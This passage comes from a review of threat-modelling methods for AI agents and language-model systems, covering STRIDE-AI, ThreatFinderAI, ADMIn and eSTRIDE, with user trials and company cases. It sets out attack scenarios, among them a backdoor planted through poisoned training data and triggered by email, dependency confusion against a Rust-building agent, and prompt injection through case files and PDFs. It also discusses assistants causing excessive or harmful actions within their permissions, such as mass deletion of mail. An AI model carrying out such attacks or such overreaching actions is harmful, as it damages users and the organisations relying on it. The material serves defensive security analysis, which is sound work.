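A large, well-known company is unlikely to sabotage its own model, but hostile web pages can still get into its training data, so the company's reputation is a better reason to assume that it is honest than to assume that its data is safe.

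Assumptions also go out of date. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team reuse them in other products that rely on the same component if the justifications still hold. The supplier of a rented model may replace it without changing its name, so the provider should record the version and review the table whenever the version changes.

### Deriving threats to an agent

These assumptions form part of a larger method. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, data sets and model parameters. They also define nine things an attacker might be able to do to an asset. Four involve reading it, from seeing everything to merely noticing when the system uses it. Four involve changing it, from full control to contributing. The ninth is preventing access. The analysis then goes as follows:

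1. For each weakness in its own system, the team records what an attacker could do to which asset.
2. It adds the assumptions about suppliers in the same terms.
3. It breaks each known attack down into the least that an attacker must be able to do.
4. It compares the two. An attack is possible if the attacker could meet all its requirements.

A backdoor attack, for instance, requires the attacker to add material to the training data and later put a trigger into the model's input. According to the mail provider's table, outsiders can add text to the training data. Anyone can also email the user a trigger phrase. The attack is therefore possible in principle, although the first step takes place at the supplier.

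A program can do the comparison. When researchers publish a new attack, the team only has to break down that attack rather than go through its system again, because its record of the system still applies. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining the method with catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, but the method and the catalogues both start from known attacks, so STRIDE-AI's questions about properties would complement the method better.

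One of their two worked examples is an agent that writes and builds Rust programs. An attacker learns the name of one of a company's internal software packages and publishes a malicious package under that name in the public registry. The attacker then gets the agent to add the package to a project without specifying the company's private registry. The build tool downloads the public version, and the malicious code runs. The agent was allowed to edit the project and to run the build, so checking either action alone would not reveal the attack. The suggested controls include a build tool that always uses the private registry and human approval for new packages.

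This example also shows a weakness in the method, whose eight asset types have no obvious place for credentials or permissions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues simply add the agent's credentials, file access and command access to the list, though these may be the most important assets an agent has. The other worked example is a system that answers questions from a company's documents. Both are demonstrations by the method's designers, and neither shows how many threats the method misses or whether other people can use it.

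*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) takes the more traditional approach of applying STRIDE to each part of a system. It covers the program that hosts the model, the model itself, the tool server, outside data stores and the server that grants permissions. Some of the resulting threats are too vague to act on, such as "AI Model Vulnerabilities", which is listed under denial of service.

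ASTRIDE automates the derivation. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system and propose threats, and a fourth combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the first three on about 1,200 automatically generated records, keeping about 200 of them for the test. Good results on such records would show that the models can reproduce generated answers, which is weak evidence that they can find threats in a real agent.

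Baek and colleagues' survey offers the broadest evidence about agents, but it provides a way to describe threats rather than a full procedure for finding them. For each kind of threat, they record which part of the system it affects, which boundary it crosses, which property it violates and in what kinds of agent researchers have tested it. This helps with attacks that enter in one place and do damage in another. They don't record the order of events, so an analyst would still need a threat tree to follow a false instruction from an email into memory and on to a payment.

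Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, of which 22 had tested attacks on agents and published materials such as code or prompts. Most of these 22 concerned prompts, memory or tools in systems with a single agent. Attacks that unfold over a long time or involve complex groups of agents received less attention. The reviewers caution that this pattern may not hold beyond the studies they selected. Still, a company with a dozen cooperating agents has less evidence to work from than the mail provider.

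### Harmful and excessive actions

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to clear out her old mail, and it deletes 12 years of messages, including her tax records. No outsider was involved, and she had given it permission to delete mail. Some critics think that confidentiality, integrity and availability are a poor way to describe failures like this.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) argues that the most serious risks also come from failures of behaviour, coordination, intention and governance. Its alternative framework is conceptual and still lacks metrics and tools. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds trust and autonomy to the three traditional properties, and extends integrity to cover legitimate inputs designed to corrupt a model's reasoning. Baek and colleagues add several properties, including goal integrity, human oversight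 and physical safety. They note that an authorised robot action can still injure someone.

Defenders of the traditional properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) reply that these can be extended to cover AI. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that they still seem the most meaningful way to describe both the safety and the security of AI, and counts preventing incorrect or harmful responses as part of integrity. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also bases its security goals for agents on the three properties. It extends integrity to the flow of control through a system, but discusses context as a further goal.

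The reply works for the deleted mail because the mailbox is an asset, the user has lost the availability of its contents, and failure analysis covers accidents as well as attacks. It works less well if the assistant orders 40 printers instead of four, or answers a customer's complaint with an insult, because nobody has lost access to information and nothing secret has leaked. Either could be called a loss of integrity, but if integrity rules out every harmful output, an analyst can no longer use it to decide what to look for.

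The critics are therefore right that something is missing, though a team doesn't need to abandon the six properties to supply it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* includes limits on an agent's actions and ways of reversing them. The mail provider could add such conditions to the profile for actions:

- The assistant deletes no more than 50 messages in one task without confirmation.
- The user can reverse any deletion for 30 days.
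- Payments without confirmation total no more than €100 a day.

An engineer can test each of these, and they limit the damage whether the cause is an injected email, a mistake by the model or a careless request. The daily total also stops the 30 payments of €90.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether existing security vocabulary is enough for agents or whether the field needs new categories. Numerical limits don't settle the question, because an insulting reply can meet the same limits as a helpful one. For messages where that difference matters, the provider would still need a person to read the draft before the assistant sends it.

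## Trials with practitioners and company systems

Mauri and Damiani worked through the solar case themselves, but other researchers have watched students, engineers and a few complete beginners look for threats. Most of these people used conventional STRIDE or ThreatFinderAI, though one small experiment also used STRIDE-AI's six properties.

### Seven people and a healthcare platform

The research project AISym4MED is building a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on them. Four experts first analysed its threats by hand. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They drew a diagram of the platform, examined ten areas of concern and listed 44 threats, including stolen credentials, deleted logs and the poisoning of a model that several institutions train together.

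Seven other people then analysed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI. According to von der Assen and colleagues, none of them indicated any knowledge of cybersecurity. Sharif's bachelor's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (2023), describes the experiment in more detail and mentions that one had professional experience in IT security. Each participant received a finished diagram, a video tutorial and written instructions. They chose the properties that mattered most, using Mauri and Damiani's definitions, placed symbols for AI assets on the diagram and uploaded it to get a list of threats. The experts' 44 threats served as the answer key.

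| Participant | Properties left out | All 44 threats in the list? | Entries in the list | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Authenticity, non-repudiation | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
| Data scientist | Availability, non-repudiation | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| Software graduate with security experience | None | Yes | 296 | 85 |
| Software graduate | Confidentiality, authenticity | No | – | 52.5 |
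| Information-systems graduate | Authenticity, authorization, non-repudiation | No | – | 52.5 |
| Pharmacist | Availability, non-repudiation | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
| Lawyer | None | No | – | 45 |

Four of the seven lists were complete, but a complete list was easy to produce. The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts' threats, and the program linked them to six broad categories of asset. Anyone who placed one symbol from each category anywhere on the diagram and filtered nothing out would have got a perfect score. Sharif acknowledges that the placement of assets "plays no role in this experiment". The lawyer missed some threats by using no actor symbols, and the information-systems graduate left out three categories.

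A perfect score also meant only that the experts' 44 threats were somewhere in the list. The shortest complete list had 296 entries, many of them the same threat repeated for different assets. If each of the experts' threats counts once, they made up 15% of that list and less than 3% of the longest one, which had 1,668 entries. Reading the longest list at one entry a minute would take almost 28 hours. Sharif accepts that the false alarms create too much work and suggests dividing the assets into smaller categories. He did not test whether the participants could pick out the threats that mattered.

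The participants' choice of properties is more relevant to STRIDE-AI. Seven people chose five different combinations for the same medical-data platform. All seven chose integrity and six chose confidentiality, but only three chose non-repudiation. One software graduate left out confidentiality, and the filter then hid some relevant threats. Von der Assen and colleagues report that the participants agreed with the experts on the properties, but this can be true only of the most popular choices.

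Choosing authenticity, authorization or non-repudiation had no effect on the list of threats, because the catalogue labelled its threats only with confidentiality, integrity and availability. Even availability seems to have mattered little, since the pharmacist and one of the data scientists left it out but still got credit for all 44 threats, including flooding the platform's interface and making its database unavailable. The catalogue may also give these threats another label. If it doesn't, the pharmacist and the data scientist missed some threats, and only two other people found all 44.

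The pharmacist's success surprised von der Assen and colleagues. Sharif excluded the pharmacist from his comparison of list lengths because he thought the result might be a coincidence.

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, which converts answers to ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. Choosing the middle answer every time gives 50, and the usual benchmark is 68, roughly the average for tested products. ThreatFinderAI's mean was 62.1, which von der Assen and colleagues call acceptable and Sharif grades as a D. Four of the seven scores were below 68. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 49 to 76, so the tool's usability could be somewhat better than average or a good deal worse.

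Sharif argues that the true score is higher because some participants lacked the right background or gave inconsistent answers. Leaving out the lawyer raises the mean to 65, still below the benchmark. Discarding low scores after seeing them is also a poor way to measure usability, and the tool is meant to help people who are not security experts.

No group did the same task without the tool, so the experiment can't show how much ThreatFinderAI helped. It does show that people with little or no security training can produce a long list of threats that contains the important ones. Someone with more knowledge then has to shorten the list.

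### The law firm's letters

The law firm that tried ThreatFinderAI writes objection letters by filling in a template with details of the customer and the case. It wanted to know whether a rented language model could do this safely. The firm's expert chose the confidentiality of customer data as the main goal. Integrity seemed less critical because an adviser would check every letter, and availability because staff could still write letters by hand.

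A cloud architect then drew the planned system. It combined the firm's existing customer database, a language model on a second cloud platform and an outside service that supplies case files. ThreatFinderAI identified ten assets and displayed the four that were relevant to confidentiality: customer information, case files, the prompt and the output. The architect set the case files aside because they belonged to a third party. Once the architect had excluded threats from the model's development, three of the six suggested threats to customer information remained:

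- Customer data leak through the prompt.
- The model's output contains customer data or copyrighted text.
- An attacker steals data from the customer database.

The firm already faced the third threat, so the architect looked for controls only for the other two. To protect the prompt, the tool suggested removing or anonymising personal data, restricting access to customer information and encrypting the connection. For the output, it suggested filtering sensitive fields, monitoring and storing the outputs, and having a person review them. The revised design would anonymise customer data automatically, log inputs and outputs, and have someone check each letter. The firm thought all these measures feasible, so this case goes further than the solar one.

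Setting the case files aside was risky. Their contents may not be the firm's secrets, but their text goes into the prompt, so an instruction hidden in one could reach the model. The three remaining threats do not include prompt injection. An architect who had also asked about the integrity of the case files would have had a reason to consider it. The log should also record the text only after it has been anonymised.

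### Checking the simulated losses

The firm and the architect saw two remaining risks. If anonymisation failed, the firm could be fined and lose customers. If copyrighted text got into a letter, the firm could face a legal dispute. They estimated how often each loss might occur in ten years and what it would cost. ThreatFinderAI then simulated the total losses.

The published results don't fit these estimates. The table applies the log-normal calculation from the solar example to each loss. All amounts are in Swiss francs.

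| Loss | Estimated events in ten years | Estimated cost per event | Mean cost per event | Mid-range number of events × mean cost | Reported "expected" loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 139,647 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 252,000 | 630,000 | 1,822,151 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 246,000 | 123,000 | 292,027 |

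For lost customers, the mid-range estimate gives about a third of the reported 1.82 million francs. Five events, the top of the estimated range, would cost about 1.26 million on average, and it would take about seven to reach the reported figure. But if the simulation drew from a Poisson distribution with a mean of seven, the number of events would fall between zero and five only 30% of the time, while the stated confidence in that range was 90%.

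The reported figures for the other two losses are also higher than the maximum number of events times the mean cost. Either the program mishandles the number of events or the published estimates are not the ones it used. Von der Assen and colleagues call the results annualised, but the numbers of events cover ten years, so 1.82 million francs would be about 182,000 a year.

The error doesn't change the order of the risks, since lost customers are the largest loss in either calculation. But it would matter to a manager comparing the losses with the money the system might save, because the reported figures add up to about 2.3 million francs and the mid-range estimates to about 0.8 million. Von der Assen and colleagues suggest letting customers choose between cheaper, partly automated letters and more expensive ones written by experts. This is sensible whichever total is right, because customers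 who knew about the language model might be less likely to leave after a mistake.

### Three methods at a small company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues looked for methods that a small company could apply to a system built on generative AI. Their search in June 2025 returned 337 papers. They kept 137 after reading the titles and abstracts, and eight after reading the full texts. They did not apply either version of STRIDE-AI because they classed it as a method for traditional machine learning.

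They chose three methods for the trial:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework of Gülen and colleagues (2024) lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data, models and processes. It is the closest of the three to STRIDE-AI.
- ADMIn starts from known attacks on data sets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI looks up threats from a diagram.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) had already tried the *ADMIn* method with the developers of two products: an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs, and a program that detects potholes and other road damage. The app's code and data were public, so theft was not a concern, but an attacker might still poison the repositories that supplied its data. The road program's training data were private and stored in the cloud, where someone could steal them. Its developers dismissed the risk of interception because they trusted their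 cloud provider.

The last step of ADMIn relates each attack to STRIDE if the team wants more information. Kumar and colleagues skipped it both times because they considered it unnecessary. The developers therefore got a usable list without naming any security properties, although nobody compared the list with one from another method.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a company system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. The system has ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows. The researchers analysed the four processes they considered to be aided by generative AI, along with the data going in and out of them. They then compared the threats from each method with OWASP's ten risk categories for language-model applications, nine of which applied.

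| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper handling of outputs | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
| Leaks of system instructions | – | – | – |
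| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Unlimited use of resources | Found | Found | Found |
| **Total out of nine** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

The STRIDE-based framework missed prompt injection, the first item on OWASP's list. This is consistent with prompt injection being hard to place under any of the six properties, but the result partly depends on how the researchers matched threats to categories. They counted tampering as covering poisoned data, which the framework doesn't list by name. They also describe the framework's evasion attacks as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass its intended logic, which is close to a description of prompt injection. If they had likewise counted evasion as covering prompt injection, all three methods would have scored four.

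The gaps shared by all the methods are harder to dismiss. No method led the researchers to a supply-chain threat, even though the company uses a language model hosted by Microsoft. Nor did any method lead them to consider that the system might act on a wrong answer. A property profile for the finished reports could have helped with this second gap, since a requirement that every figure match the customer's records would lead an analyst to ask what happens when the model invents one.

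Coverage of OWASP's categories is a crude measure. A vague mention of poisoning counts as much as a detailed account of how an attacker could do it, and false alarms don't lower the score. ThreatFinderAI may also have had an advantage, because one of its catalogues comes from OWASP.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the three methods on seven criteria, including usefulness, effort and how well they would fit existing work. ThreatFinderAI came first on every criterion. All three methods did worst on threats that arise from how people use the system. The team particularly valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and leaks. One member wrote about leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

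But the team had only read a report on the methods and had not used them. Its high rating of ThreatFinderAI for effort is therefore a guess, and people who had used the tool on the healthcare platform gave it middling scores. The team's requests for templates, a short training session and a link to its task-tracking system are probably more reliable, because they concern its own work.

Other industrial examples are scarce. Von der Assen and colleagues cite one from telecommunications, a threat model by Habler and colleagues for Open RAN. Open RAN is a mobile network design that lets operators combine equipment from different makers. The threat model applies only to that architecture, and von der Assen and colleagues point out that it doesn't evaluate a general method.

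### Time and missed threats in conventional STRIDE

Researchers have measured conventional STRIDE more carefully. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 master's students over three years. The detailed results below are from the first 41, who worked in ten teams on a publishing system for digital newspapers. These students had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, which is more training than most practitioners get. Two security experts checked each team's threats against a standard catalogue.

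| Measure | Average for a team |
|---|---|
| Working time, in person-hours | 25.1 |
| Correct threats found | 21.1 |
| Incorrect threats reported | 4.9 |
| Threats overlooked | 38.7 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% |
| Share of existing threats that the team found | 36% |

Identifying one correct threat took an average of 33 minutes of work. Writing the threats up took about as long as finding them, so the overall rate was only 0.9 correct threats an hour. Teams that spent more time did not find more.

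Individual teams found between 13% and 96% of the threats that applied to their part of the system, so the average of 36% is a poor guide to what any one team will achieve. The team that found 96% had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and also reported the most incorrect threats.

Working by hand, the students reported mostly genuine threats but missed more than half of those present. On the healthcare platform, the successful users of ThreatFinderAI missed none of the threats the experts had identified but got hundreds of superfluous entries. The comparison is rough because the systems and counting rules differed, but it suggests using a catalogue to check an analysis done by hand.

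Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in their catalogue, so a team could have missed others that were not counted. The participants were students, and the system had no machine learning. Still, the figures give a team some idea of how much time to set aside. If STRIDE-AI took as long per threat, identifying the 26 threats in LIGHT's table would take about 14 hours, or 29 hours with documentation. The failure analysis would probably add to that.

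Teams also need time to decide which listed threats are genuine, and diagrams may help less with this than STRIDE's reliance on them suggests. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on checking whether a STRIDE analysis is complete, in which Mbaka and colleagues found that written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams. This is mildly encouraging for STRIDE-AI, whose failure analysis produces written descriptions of what can go wrong.

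*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a related experiment planned with practitioners. It would test whether advice from a language model helps them recognise genuine threats, and whether adding a diagram helps further. The results would be useful to anyone who has to check a list as long as 1,668 entries.

### Starting from prioritised properties

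The best evidence for starting with properties comes from the car industry. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared conventional STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE. In eSTRIDE, analysts add the important assets to the data flow diagram, along with each asset's security objectives and their priorities. They then follow the most important assets through the diagram and consider only threats to those assets' high-priority objectives. If confidentiality is a high priority for an asset, for example, they look for information disclosure. STRIDE-AI pairs properties with threats in the same way, but its profiles have no priorities.

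Seven industrial experts analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's electronic control units. A team of three used STRIDE and a team of four used eSTRIDE. After three hours of training, each team had three hours to draw a diagram and three to analyse it. The teams were about equally productive, but the eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether attacks were feasible. The STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

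One team per method is very little evidence, since a single talented member could account for the difference. The eSTRIDE team had an extra person, though that person was a trainee, and a member of the STRIDE team arrived half an hour late for the last session. The teams also estimated the priority of their own threats, and a team that has spent hours discussing high-priority objectives may be quicker to call a threat important.

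In a 2021 paper of the same title, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues reported on two industrial cases. Again the methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, and eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

These studies support deciding what matters about each asset before looking for threats. They don't show whether the benefit came from naming the properties or from ranking them. A STRIDE-AI team could easily do both by marking each entry in a profile as high or low priority. For example, LIGHT might give high priority to the integrity of its training labels and low priority to the authenticity of its surplus raw data.

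Ranking may also lead analysts to overlook a low-priority threat, such as copying a spam filter, that makes a serious attack easier. A team that has to skip low-priority threats should at least check whether any of them is a step towards a high-priority one.

### What practitioners worry about

Most surveys that might help teams set these priorities measure how worried or well informed people are, which is a poor substitute for a count of attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning. They found that those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but found no such link for those with a background in machine learning.

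The contrast is weaker than it appears. The two results for security had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning had 0.101 and 0.056. (A p-value is the probability of finding at least as strong a link by chance if none exists.) The usual threshold of 0.05 falls between 0.035 and 0.056, but those two values are close. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six such tests, and neither security result would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They recruited the 12 participants through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, so the sample may not be typical.

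Larger studies had broadly similar results. Kakkad and colleagues cite research at 28 organisations, which found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. They also cite Bieringer and colleagues, who found that people at small companies often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. This confusion is a problem for a catalogue that covers only one of the two, but less of a problem for STRIDE-AI, because either kind of attack can violate the same property.

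Practitioners' low concern may sometimes be reasonable. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the attackers that researchers imagine with how companies use AI. Earlier studies had found low to medium concern among practitioners, and Grosse and colleagues suggest this may be because companies give others little access to their models, which keeps the attack surface small. The developers of the road-damage program reasoned similarly when they dismissed denial of service because only known clients could use the program.

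A team should therefore record who can reach each asset as well as which security properties the asset needs. This access can change quickly when a company adds a language model. At the company with the email system, any customer who can send a PDF can supply text to the model.
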